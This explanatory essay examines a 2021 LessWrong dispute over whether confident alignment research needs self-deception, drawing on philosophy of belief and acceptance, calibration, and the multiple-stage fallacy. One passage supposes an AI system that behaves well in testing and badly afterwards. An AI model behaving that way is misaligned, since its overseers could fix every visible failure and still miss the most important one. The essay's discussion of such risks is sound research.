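# Does Confident AI Alignment Research Require Self-Deception?

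## The 2021 dispute over confidence in alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers have to assume things they cannot check. The dispute is over whether doing this work well requires them to believe those assumptions more firmly than their evidence allows. One view is that researchers who keep doubting their own models never develop them far enough to learn anything. The opposing view is that people can fully work through a doubtful idea without believing it, and that many routinely do.

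In October 2021, two people on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether confident alignment research requires self-deception. They were commenting on Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), which describes her time as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, and around its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

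### How the exchange went

The argument started with hiring. A MIRI researcher wrote that the institute had selected its researchers mainly for philosophical competence, and partly for agreement with its own philosophical views because there are few objective tests of such competence. A critic of MIRI replied that this did not sound healthy for a group trying to find the truth. The critic wrote that MIRI should experiment with learning from people outside its usual outlook, perhaps through a visiting scholars programme with fixed terms, so that visitors would feel free to disagree.

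The researcher thought this would be very good if it worked, but people had tried and kept running into "inferential distance", the forum's term for how much background one person has to explain before another can follow the argument.

Another commenter, the defender of confidence in the rest of the exchange, then argued that seeking out disagreement has drawbacks, sometimes prohibitive ones, which people overlook because they treat the practice as a virtue in itself. The defender attributed this to "epistemic learned helplessness", a habit of distrusting one's own judgement of arguments. The critic replied that giving up on outsiders after some failed conversations looked more like helplessness than talking to them did. The critic imagined two executives on the verge of building a human-level AI. One thinks MIRI is wrong but wants to hear it out, while the other dismisses the conversation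 as learned helplessness and wants to switch the system on. The critic asked which of them was right.

Another reader asked how helplessness was relevant. The defender replied that anyone working on alignment, or on a technical question of comparable difficulty, must be able to reach high confidence in their own models of the problem. Otherwise, the defender argued, doubts about their assumptions and about what other clever people think will keep interrupting their thinking.

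The critic replied that this did not seem true in their own case, because they thought through the details of exotic hypotheticals all the time. They suspected that the defender was recommending self-deception, meaning adopting a belief because it benefits the believer, despite their own evidence against it. The critic wrote that if self-deception was necessary, it should be a "temporary suspension of belief" and not a lasting conviction that keeps people from talking to those who disagree.

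The defender denied having proposed self-deception. The defender wrote that self-deception is bad on average, and that choosing it is nearly always a bad decision because nobody can tell in advance when it will help. On this account, real confidence develops on its own as a person builds a good model, and only an outsider who cannot see the model would mistake that confidence for self-deception.

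So neither of them was defending self-deception by the end. They still disagreed about whether the work needs high confidence and whether a researcher in this field can reach it honestly.

In another comment in the thread, the MIRI researcher who had written about hiring said that one should not be very confident when so many equally smart and informed people hold different views. The researcher added that one should still often act in ways an observer couldn't distinguish from confidence, because that is how a person works with their own view of a problem. The researcher felt gloomy about the prospects of their current line of work but was continuing it. Both this researcher and the critic report working without high confidence, which counts against a strict "must". This doesn't settle much, because we can't tell from either report how good the work was or whether more conviction would have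 improved it.

### Hard assumptions and weak feedback

The dispute depends on the role of hard assumptions in alignment research. A hard assumption is a doubtful claim that a line of research depends on and that nobody can easily test before doing the work.

One example is the claim that today's methods will carry over to much more capable systems. Developers now train AI systems partly by having people rate answers and rewarding the system for answers that rate well. This works to the extent that the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. A team that spends three years refining the method is betting that something like it will still work on a system whose answers no unaided person can check. The team can learn something from stand-in experiments, for instance by pairing a deliberately ill-informed rater with a somewhat better-informed system, but these experiments cannot test the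 assumption that their results will hold for the more capable system.

Another example is the claim that failures will be visible early enough to correct. Most engineering relies on this, because people build something, see what breaks and repair it. If AI systems fail in small and public ways before they fail in large ones, then research on monitoring and repair is a sensible use of a career. But if a system could behave well during testing and badly afterwards, researchers could fix every failure they found and still miss the most important one.

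Feedback on claims like these is weak, partly because it comes late. A programmer who is wrong about how software behaves finds out within minutes, when the program crashes, but a researcher who is wrong about systems that do not yet exist may not find out for ten years, or until it is too late to use the answer. Failed experiments are also hard to interpret. When a method fails in an experiment on a stand-in for those systems, the problem may be the method or the stand-in, and the researcher cannot tell which from the result alone.

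The more awkward problem is that a hard assumption and its negation often predict nearly the same observations for years. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 50% to the claim that serious failures will show themselves early. A year goes by in which every failure that came to light was small and developers fixed it. She would have expected such a year with 90% probability if the claim were true. If the claim were false she would still have expected it with, say, 80% probability, since a hidden failure is one that has not come to light. Bayes' rule, which tells her how far to move, gives

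0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

A year of observation has changed her estimate by only three percentage points. The figures are invented, but whatever the figures, an observation changes a probability only to the extent that it is more likely under one rival claim than another. A researcher whose confidence is too high or too low can therefore go a long time without seeing much evidence that would correct it.

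### Credence and calibration

A person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, like the number in that example. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is about as likely as drawing a red card from a shuffled pack has a credence of about 50% in rain. Credences can be vague, and most people never write theirs down, but the dispute makes little sense without something like this idea, because "confidence that exceeds the evidence" means a credence higher than the evidence supports.

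Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, she is well calibrated at that level. A person can be calibrated and know very little. For example, someone who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. A daily forecaster learns every evening whether she was right, but an alignment researcher may hold only four or five hard assumptions in a career, and some of them may never be confirmed or refuted. Nobody can look up her record on claims of this kind, and the best available substitute is her record on easier questions, which may not carry over. This made the argument on LessWrong difficult to resolve, because neither the defender nor the critic could show whether confident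 alignment researchers' assumptions had come true as often as their confidence implied.

### Gears-level models

The defender's answer to the charge of self-deception relied on gears-level models, which describe how a thing's parts produce its behaviour, making the effects of changing a part predictable. A child may know only that a bicycle usually moves when someone pedals. Someone who knows that the pedals turn a chainring, which pulls a chain, which turns the back wheel, can also predict what will happen if the chain snaps or somebody fits a larger chainring. That person is confident about what a snapped chain would do without having seen one, and without any self-deception.

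According to the defender, good research models work the same way. If a model captures some part of the problem, this will be obvious to the researcher who holds it, so high confidence in that part is justified.

The bicycle example makes this plausible, but a bicycle's owner can check her model in seconds. The mathematical parts of an alignment argument may be nearly as checkable, since a proof can convince its author for good reasons. A hard assumption is by definition difficult to check, and a sense that the model obviously fits is weaker evidence when the model has not been tested. The defender restricted the claim to the part of the problem that the model captures, and granted that some fields do not admit good gears-level models. The thread never established whether alignment is one of those fields, and this seems to be a crux. Honest confidence is available to researchers if they can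 build gears-level models of systems that do not exist yet, but if they can't, then on the defender's own account this kind of confidence is basically out of reach.

The defender defined "high" confidence as substantially more confidence than one gives to a typical competing model in the same field. Suppose there are ten rival models, exactly one of which is right, and a researcher gives her own 28% and each of the other nine 8%. She has high confidence in the defender's sense while thinking she is 72% likely to be wrong, so this kind of confidence doesn't require self-deception. But such modest confidence would not obviously relieve the doubts the defender was worried about. If her plan needs five independent assumptions and she gives each of them 80%, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, however unlikely the rival models are.

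### Learned helplessness and modesty

The defender argued against two attitudes that people often confuse. One is epistemic learned helplessness, which means declining to trust one's own judgement of arguments because one has often been persuaded by bad ones. The blogger Scott Alexander introduced the phrase in an essay of that name, using history books as an example. A reader with no training in ancient history might be convinced by a book that redates the pharaohs, then by a rebuttal, then by the author's reply to the rebuttal. She may sensibly conclude that, in this area, her finding an argument convincing is little evidence that it is true, and stick with the textbook.

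The defender had no objection to her. Nobody can study every subject deeply enough to form trustworthy models, so this attitude is correct in some subjects. The complaint was about people who carry it over from subjects they have never studied to the problem they work on every day. The defender noted that even people badly afflicted by it do not wonder whether they can drive a car. It usually spreads only to questions that look difficult or controversial, and alignment is both.

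Modest epistemology is the view that one should rarely trust one's own reasoning over the average view of comparably informed people. Suppose five friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and four calculate that each person owes 43 dollars while the fifth calculates 45. If the fifth friend is modest, she switches to 43 before rechecking her sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued against this outlook in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came up in the thread. The critic, working from memory, thought that by the book's standard a person could disagree with the authorities if she had a solid grasp of how they reached their conclusion.

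The defender treated modesty as a milder name for learned helplessness, but a person can have one without the other. A reader of history books shows learned helplessness when she distrusts her judgement because she has been fooled before, even if she doesn't know what anyone else thinks. Modesty can lead someone with an excellent record at arithmetic to defer to four friends because they outnumber him.

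Arguments from modesty can also make people more confident. Taylor recalls that when she doubted that human-level AI was near, someone in the community told her that she must then think herself better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how well one reasons. This person was urging her to defer to one admired figure rather than to an average of opinions, and the argument pushed her towards a bold view that the people around her already held. She adds that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this method. A group can be very sure of something while many of its members have little independent confidence in it. The critic raised a similar worry in the thread, complaining that the discussion had left out groupthink and information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others did before them.

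### Three questions in one

The dispute becomes easier to handle once its parts are separate:

- **Does the work need confidence?** The critic said no, on the strength of their own experience, and the defender said yes. This is mostly a question about psychology: can people carry a long chain of reasoning forward from a premise they doubt, and do it well?
- **Must that confidence exceed the evidence?** A person can think that confidence is necessary and still answer no, as the defender did, if building a good model supplies the evidence along with the confidence. The answer may differ between the parts of a research programme that someone can check and the hard assumptions underneath.
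- **What would inflating it cost?** Self-deception is necessary only if the answer to both of the other questions is yes, and even then it might cost more than the research is worth. The costs matter in any case, because people can drift into inflated confidence without needing it. The critic's proviso about a temporary suspension suggests two things they probably depend on: how long the inflated belief lasts, and whether it stops the person who holds it from listening to anyone else.

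## Belief, working acceptance, supposition and self-deception

In the 2021 exchange, "confidence" and "belief" referred to several states of mind, and a person can be in one without being in the others. For example, someone can build on an assumption for years without believing it, or come to believe it without noticing the change.

Suppose a researcher spends two years refining a method for training AI systems on human ratings. Her work depends on the assumption that the method will carry over to much more capable systems. She thinks this is only 10% likely, but goes ahead because success would be worth a great deal. Four questions help to identify her attitude to the assumption: what odds she would bet at, what she would tell a funder, how she treats contrary evidence, and whether she keeps the same attitude outside work.

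### Belief and credence

If her credence in the assumption is 10%, fair odds are nine to one against it. She could stake £10 on the assumption to win £90 and expect to break even, since 0.1 × £90 − 0.9 × £10 = 0. Nobody could settle the bet for years, but imagining it helps separate how likely she thinks the assumption is from how attached she is to the project.

Belief is cruder than degree of belief, because people ordinarily say either that they believe something or that they don't. In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) counts someone as believing a claim when her degree of belief in it is above 0.5. By that standard, the researcher believes her assumption is false.

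She can't change this just by deciding to. If a donor offered her a million pounds to believe the assumption by tomorrow morning, she could say she believed it, and she might persuade herself over some months, but she couldn't believe it by then. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) centres on this point. Cohen treated belief as an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true, and contrasted it with acceptance, which is voluntary.

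### Acceptance

Cohen defines accepting a claim as adopting a policy of using it as a premise. He asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror may feel sure of a defendant's guilt because of a newspaper story that the court has excluded. She can't stop feeling sure at will, but she can leave the story out of her premises when she votes.

Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while a person either accepts a premise or doesn't. He added that someone who accepts some premises also accepts whatever she sees that they imply, which isn't true of belief. For example, an author may believe every sentence in her long book and still believe that the book contains a mistake.

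This matters for research with several doubtful steps, like the earlier plan that needed five assumptions, each 80% likely. A researcher who accepts all five can reason from them as though they were settled, however long the argument gets. Her credence in the conclusion is still low, and she needs to remember that when deciding whether to pursue the plan.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is also relevant. For example, a traveller who must not miss her flight may assume heavy traffic when deciding when to leave, although she thinks the roads will probably be clear. She would still be foolish to bet on a jam at even odds. The researcher can likewise take her assumption for granted when she designs experiments. But if an AI company asked her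 whether it could rely on the method to keep a powerful system safe, she should drop the assumption and base her answer on her 10% estimate.

The distinction between acceptance and belief has a well-known precedent in the philosophy of science. Bas van Fraassen held that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is "empirically adequate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*), which means roughly that it is right about everything people can observe. A physicist could then use a theory of electrons in all her calculations without believing that electrons exist. Some critics, including Simon Blackburn and Paul Horwich, have questioned whether this kind of acceptance differs from belief.

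Van Fraassen's view only partly helps the alignment researcher. His scientist still believes what the theory implies about observable things, but the researcher doubts whether her method will work on more capable systems, and that is something observable. To build on an assumption she thinks is 10% likely to be true, she needs the looser, practical kind of acceptance that Bratman described.

### Supposition

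Supposing a claim means taking it as true during a piece of reasoning, to see what follows. The researcher can suppose that her method works on very capable systems, work out what the human raters would have to check if it did, and then suppose the opposite. She can also suppose things she knows to be false. Evidence against the claim doesn't undermine the reasoning, because she isn't asking whether the claim is true.

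Bratman insisted that acceptance is more than supposition. Over the two years, the researcher hires an assistant, books computing time and turns down another project because of her assumption. Supposing something for an afternoon wouldn't commit her to any of that.

### Suspension of judgement

A person who suspends judgement neither believes nor disbelieves a claim while the question is open. Friedman argued in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that this takes more than lacking a belief. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it.

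Thinking about a question isn't enough to suspend judgement on it either. In one of Friedman's examples, a man starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother was once a juror in a bank robbery trial, but the plumber calls and he drops the question before forming a belief or suspending judgement. Resisting belief also isn't enough, because the reason for resisting may have nothing to do with what is true. Someone terrified of spiders, for example, may refuse to form any view about how well spiders see because he can't bear to think about them. Friedman concluded that suspending judgement involves an attitude of its own, a kind of settled indecision about the answer.

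Friedman allows that a person who suspends judgement may favour one side. It is less clear whether the researcher could lean nine to one against her assumption and still count as undecided, and many people would say that she has made up her mind. *Friedman on suspended judgment* tentatively adds that the person must intend to reach a judgement. Under this requirement, a researcher who had given up on ever settling the question would not be suspending judgement.

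Friedman also finds it plausible that people can suspend judgement for reasons unrelated to evidence, like a fan who thinks it lucky to stay agnostic about whether his team will win. So a researcher might suspend judgement on an assumption because she works better that way. But suspension doesn't give her a premise, so she would still have to accept or suppose the assumption to build on it. Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, proposes that what a person suspends is acceptance itself, which seems to make it hard to suspend judgement on an assumption while accepting it.

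### Self-deception with and without intention

Philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another. The deceiver knows that a claim is false and deliberately gets someone else to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that two paradoxes arise when the same person plays both parts. The static paradox is that she would have to believe the claim and its negation at the same time. The dynamic paradox is that she would have to follow a plan she knows to be a trick, and knowing this ought to stop it from working.

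Donald Davidson retained the idea that self-deception is intentional and explained how it is possible by proposing that the mind is divided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* says that, on his account, a person can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as she keeps them apart and never believes the contradiction as a whole. The unwelcome belief motivates the self-deception. The researcher tries to convince herself that her assumption is true because she recognises that it is probably false and that two years of her life depend on it.

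Davidson denied that this turns her into two agents, but the account still needs a barrier that hides her own intention from her. Many philosophers, including others who think self-deception is intentional, would rather explain it without special divisions of the mind.

Mele argued that the comparison with lying had caused the trouble in the first place. He agreed that people can deceive themselves on purpose. In his example, a forgetful prankster called Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing this to be false, and believes the entry when he reads it weeks later. But ordinary self-deception isn't like this, and Mele proposed four conditions that are together enough for it:

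1. The belief that the person acquires is false.
2. She treats evidence about it in a biased way because of what she wants.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite conclusion better.

These conditions don't require an intention, and the person need never have believed the truth. They do require that the belief be false, which is difficult to apply to hard assumptions because nobody may know for decades whether they are true. Mele allowed that a person may be self-deceived even when an improbable belief happens to be true, so the test here is whether the person handled the evidence in a biased way.

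He described several ways it happens. After a journal rejects his paper, Don hopes that the referees were wrong and decides that they misunderstood a complex point. When he rereads their comments weeks later, he sees that they were right. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her philosophical views searches the texts for support, finds some obscure passages and misses the obvious evidence that he didn't.

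Mele also drew on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while among men the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When Kunda presented the hazard as modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The experiment is decent evidence that a threat changes how people weigh an argument, but nothing in it suggests that the women intended to protect a belief. It also doesn't show how often such bias is strong enough to count as self-deception.

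The researcher could go the same way. Suppose that over two years she gets ten results, five favouring her assumption and five counting against it, each strong enough to double or halve the odds. Taken fairly, they cancel out and leave her at 10%. But experiments on stand-ins for future systems are easy to explain away, and she blames the stand-in for four of the five bad results. The odds she reaches are

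(1/9) × 2⁵ × (1/2) = 16/9,

which is a credence of 64%. Each excuse may have sounded reasonable when she made it. She now believes an assumption to which her evidence still gives 10%, and at no point did she decide to deceive herself.

Critics of accounts like Mele's ask why people's strong wishes bias their beliefs only some of the time. Don also wanted his paper to be ready before he submitted it, yet he spent another week looking for objections. Some philosophers infer that an intention must be present when bias appears and absent when it doesn't. Mele replied that the difference could be how much Don minded being wrong. He was anxious not to submit a bad paper, but cared much less about wrongly blaming the referees afterwards. If this is right, bias seems especially likely with hard assumptions, since a researcher who is wrong about one may face no consequences for years.

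This is a problem for the defender's position in 2021. Choosing to deceive oneself may well be a mistake, but people can deceive themselves without choosing to. The defender also claimed that the difference between real confidence and self-deception is very obvious from the inside. Don didn't see the difference until weeks later, and the researcher at 64% would say that she had simply followed her results.

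### The same project under each attitude

The table gives the researcher's answers to the four questions. The belief row shows what she would answer if good evidence had convinced her, and the self-deception row uses the 64% from the example.

| Attitude | Odds she would bet at | What she would tell a funder | Contrary evidence | After work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 10% | Nine to one against | "It probably won't hold, but it's worth trying." | Lowers the 10% | Continues |
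| Belief | Better than even | "I think this will hold." | Lowers her confidence and may end the belief | Continues |
| Acceptance | Nine to one against | "We're building on this, and I give it 10%." | Lowers her credence, and she drops the premise if the project stops being worthwhile | Can stop, since it belongs to the project |
| Supposition | Nine to one against | "If this holds, here is what follows." | Makes no difference to the exercise | Ends with the piece of reasoning |
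| Suspension | Declines, or follows her leaning | "I haven't made up my mind." | Weighs it, and may settle the question | Continues while the question is open |
| Self-deception | Nearly two to one in favour | "I think this will hold." | Explains it away | Continues |

The believer and the self-deceived researcher tell the funder the same thing, and both are sincere. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who takes out a loan despite signs that her business is failing, because she has persuaded herself that things are improving. Her lender would learn little by asking whether she meant what she said. A funder would likewise learn more by asking what results have counted against the assumption and how the researcher interpreted them.

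### What "temporary suspension of belief" could mean

The critic's phrase from the 2021 exchange has at least three readings.

Read literally, it means withholding judgement. The researcher would stop thinking her assumption is probably false and become undecided. This doesn't fit the problem very well, because the defender complained that people without confidence can't follow their own thoughts far enough. An undecided researcher isn't confident, and she has no premise to work from.

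It could also mean pretending that the assumption is true, as an audience goes along with a play. The wording resembles the phrase "suspension of disbelief", and the researcher could pretend in this way without changing her bets. But the critic had just said that they think through exotic hypotheticals all the time, and was proposing temporary suspension for people who find that doing so isn't enough. The critic therefore probably meant something stronger than pretending.

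The remaining possibility is that the researcher temporarily sets aside her belief that the assumption is probably false. She still has her doubts, but she doesn't let them interrupt her for a week, or until she finishes a draft. This seems the most plausible reading, because it deals with the interruptions the defender described and contrasts naturally with the lasting conviction the critic objected to. The critic was replying quickly, though, and may not have distinguished setting doubts aside from pretence.

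When she sets her doubts aside, she may only be accepting the assumption for the week, or she may be temporarily inflating her belief in it. If a colleague asks her midweek for the odds, nine to one against would indicate acceptance, while a sincere answer of even odds would indicate inflated belief, even if it lasts only until Friday. The critic may have been willing to allow even this, having begun by granting that self-deception might be necessary.

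### When acceptance turns into belief

After relying on the assumption every day for two years, the researcher may no longer doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "the tendency to believe what one practices" as one of the processes that can change a person's mind without her continued attention. Ordinary bias would contribute to this change. Mele notes that people testing a hypothesis look for confirming instances more than disconfirming ones, even when they hold the hypothesis only tentatively.

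The imagined bet shows whether her attitude has changed. If her odds have gone from nine to one against to even, and she can point to results that justify the change, she has learned something. If her odds have changed without such results, her acceptance has become a belief her evidence doesn't support. Whether this is self-deception depends on the cause, because a belief produced by habit alone would be an ordinary mistake. In practice she will also have a motive, since nobody likes to think they have wasted two years, and she probably can't tell how much that motive contributed.

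She may also be wrong about having come to believe it. The Alignment Forum's *Self-Deception* retells Eliezer Yudkowsky's story about a woman who decided at school to act as if she believed in God, and who said she had come to believe. Yudkowsky noticed that she kept saying "I believe in God" and never "There is a God", and that she talked about the benefits of believing rather than what God would do. He concluded that she only believed that she believed. That is a lot to infer from one conversation, but a researcher could be in the same position if she defended her assumption in every argument and still refused an even bet on it.

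### Confidence for the sake of a team

Now suppose the researcher leads a team and tells it every Monday that the method will work, though privately she would still bet nine to one against it. She isn't deceiving herself, because her attitude to the assumption hasn't changed, even though she speaks confidently.

Whether she is deceiving the team depends on how its members understand her. Cohen asked whether we should presume that people assert what they believe or what they accept. If everyone on the team knows that "this will work" means "this is what we are building on", she has announced a premise and misled nobody. If a junior colleague takes it as a forecast and turns down another job because of it, she has misled him, even if she meant well.

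Her performance may soon start to change her beliefs. The biologist Robert Trivers, whose theory Mele discusses, proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, since people who believe their own falsehoods don't look nervous when they tell them. Mele didn't try to settle whether Trivers was right. But if the theory is even partly true, a leader who has to sound certain every week has a reason to start believing what she says, and she could come to believe it through the same gradual misreading of results that took the researcher from 10% to 64%.

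## The argument that hard technical work needs confidence

The defender of confidence in the 2021 exchange never set the case out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Good work on a hard problem needs long chains of thought.
2. Doubts about each assumption break the chain.
3. Only high confidence in one's own model silences those doubts.
4. So people who work on hard problems need high confidence in their own models.

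The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "high confidence" means the same thing throughout.

### Long chains of thought

Some problems need long chains of reasoning. On page forty of a proof, a mathematician may rely on a result from page three, and she will never get that far if she stops to question that result every few minutes. A researcher asking how a very capable AI system would behave has to assume something about how it learns, work out what goals that learning would produce, and then ask what a system with those goals would do in a new situation.

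The need for confidence probably depends more on how far a researcher goes between checks than on the total length of the work. A programmer may write a thousand lines in a week, but she runs the code as she goes and catches most mistakes before building on them. A lot of alignment work on existing systems is similar. The premise that hard technical work needs confidence applies mainly to long stretches of work without a check.

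In that kind of work, the length of an argument is itself a reason to doubt it. If a researcher gets each step right 99% of the time and her mistakes are independent, a 50-step argument has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no mistakes. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) give long chains of logic as one reason scientists overrate what they understand, and warn them against trusting their own reasoning too much. So a researcher has the least reason to be sure of her conclusions in the work that seems to need confidence most.

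### The sum that interrupts

The defender described two thoughts that interrupt people as they work. One is that some clever person disagrees, which raises the separate question of how much disagreement should count. The other is about the odds that the whole plan works. A researcher whose plan needs five assumptions, each 80% likely, is halfway through the details of the fifth when she multiplies the probabilities, gets 33%, and wonders why she is bothering.

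Whether 33% is the right answer depends on how the assumptions are related. A conditional credence is the probability a person gives to one claim on the supposition that another is true, and the correct rule for several claims uses these:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The researcher can multiply her plain 80%s only if learning that some of the assumptions hold would not change the probability of the rest. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three, because after the first blue bean the other ninety-nine are certain to be blue. Someone who multiplied a hundred thirds together would conclude that such a run was practically impossible.

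Her assumptions may be a little like the beans. Suppose that all five are more likely if AI develops gradually. She might give the first 80%, and each of the others 95% on the supposition that the earlier ones hold. Then the plan has a chance of

0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.65,

which is nearly double her first answer, although she can still give each assumption 80% when she considers it alone.

Dependence between the assumptions can also lower the plan's chance of working. Her plan might assume that progress will be slow enough for people to keep checking AI systems, and also that powerful AI assistants will arrive soon enough to help them check. Whatever makes one of these more likely makes the other less likely. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five assumptions always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each assumption is then 80% likely to hold, but the plan never works. If we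 know only that each assumption is 80% likely, the plan's chance of working could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". The main example in the entry *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was at most about 2%.

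By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. According to the entry, a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's mistake was more likely about the later stages, because if Trump won the first four, he was much stronger than Silver had thought. People find it hard to revise their views enough when they only imagine such a surprise.

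People also forget that there may be more than one way to succeed. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates. The alignment researcher's plan may rely on human raters to check a system's answers, when other AI systems might be able to do this instead. If she has a 33% chance of succeeding by the main route and a 20% chance of rescuing the plan when that route fails, her total chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 46%.

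The last problem is that people like to give middling probabilities. Someone who splits a plan into ten steps and isn't comfortable going above 80% for any of them will put its overall chance of success at 11% or less, however good the plan is. To reach 90% overall, she would have to give each step about 99%, which sounds overconfident to people who have read about overconfidence. A sceptic can also make the plan look hopeless by listing more steps.

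Yudkowsky recommended giving up the method, which seems too strong. He had also criticised the blogger jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going right. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating how high the answer would need to be for him to sign up. He did concede some of the risks, as his first version had so many categories for miscellaneous failures that they implied a 75% chance of cryonics failing for "other reasons".

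jefftk defended the method more generally because breaking a plan into steps makes people notice what has to go right, and this helps against the usual tendency to underestimate how long things take. Businesses use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will end up buying something, and he thought it worked much better for this than guessing the final figure. This is some evidence for the method, but a business can count how many people reached each step last month. The alignment researcher has no such counts.

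She could also make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about arguments that list alternative ways for something to happen. If the researcher answers her doubts by thinking of five backup plans, gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent, she calculates a 67% chance that at least one works. But if all five would fail for the same reason, her real chance is 20%.

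So the interrupting thought is sometimes correct, and a researcher shouldn't want to silence it for good. She needs to calculate the plan's odds carefully when she decides whether to take it on, and again when she learns something relevant. Repeating the calculation in the middle of a derivation gains her nothing, because her probabilities haven't changed. She can also use the calculation to find the plan's weakest assumption. If one of the five turns out to be 60% likely and the others 85%, she knows which to examine before spending another year on the rest.

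The defender could be right that some people can't stop returning to the sum, but the critic reported no such trouble. The premise that doubts break the chain seems true of only some researchers.

### How much confidence would be enough

The argument doesn't easily support the claim that *only* high confidence can silence doubts. The researcher who gave her assumption a 10% chance of being true could still accept it as a premise for two years, and people can also reason from a supposition they don't believe. Either approach might let a researcher finish a long argument. The claim holds only if these alternatives fail in practice, and its defender didn't show that they do.

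The defender counts a researcher as highly confident if she rates her own model well above the average rival, which makes the requirement for confidence easier to meet. The defender's reason for the requirement is that a researcher who doesn't rate her model that highly would do better to spend her time looking at other people's ideas.

Suppose the researcher has the same 33% credence in the model behind her plan, and the remaining 67% is divided among seven rival models, an average of about 9.6% each. Her model is then about three and a half times as probable as the average rival, but still probably false.

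This weaker confidence lets her answer some doubts. If she wonders whether she would be better off with another model, she can reply that hers is the most likely of the eight. But she can't use it to refute the multiplication, because that is how she got the 33%. She can only accept the result and continue because a model that is probably wrong may still be the best one available.

That might well be enough to keep her working. If so, researchers on hard problems would need only a reason to prefer their own model to the usual alternatives, which is a much weaker conclusion than the argument first seems to reach.

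The definition may even be too weak for the defender's purposes. Suppose that one of the seven rivals has a 40% chance and the other six share 27%. The average rival still has about 9.6%, so the researcher still counts as highly confident in her model, even though she considers it second best. She might have good reasons to stick with it, for example if hundreds of people were already working on the likeliest model. But those reasons would be about where her effort is most useful and would have little to do with her confidence.

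The defender later claims that a good model obviously fits, which seems to require more confidence than this. Nobody would say that a model with a 33% chance of being right obviously fits. If the argument needs this stronger confidence, comparing well with the average rival doesn't provide it, and the argument depends on whether building a model does.

### Whether gears justify confidence

The term "gears-level" comes from *Gears in understanding*, a LessWrong post by Valentine, who offered three tests of how far a model has this property. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer from that? How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one part is different? If you forgot one part, could you work it out from the others?

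Valentine's main example was a box with a gear sticking out at each end. Someone who can't see inside has no idea which way the right-hand gear will turn when she turns the left-hand one. Once she looks inside and sees a row of interlocking gears, she can follow the motion from one to the next. If a man then tells her that the last gear turns the other way, either he or her model is wrong, no matter how many people agree with him.

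Gears-ness, as Valentine describes it, has nothing to do with whether a model is true. Valentine compares it to the sharpness of the lines on a road map and writes that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness". A person can safely disregard Joe only after gathering evidence that her model matches the box. This weakens the defender's view where it is most attractive, in explaining how someone could be confident about a complicated thing without wishful thinking.

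A street map of Leeds would pass all three tests even in Sheffield, because its roads all connect and a reader could work out where an erased junction had been. Someone using it there would still get lost. The gears give the user confidence only that if this is the right map, the station is two streets north. She needs some other reason to think it is the right map, and walking two streets north to check is a good way to get one.

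An alignment researcher can be in the same position but unable to take the walk. She can be nearly certain that if a system learns in a particular way, it will end up with a particular kind of goal, while having very little evidence about how future systems will learn. If she feels sure of her whole model because its parts fit together well, she has mistaken confidence that her conclusions follow from her assumptions for confidence that those assumptions are true.

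### What understanding feels like

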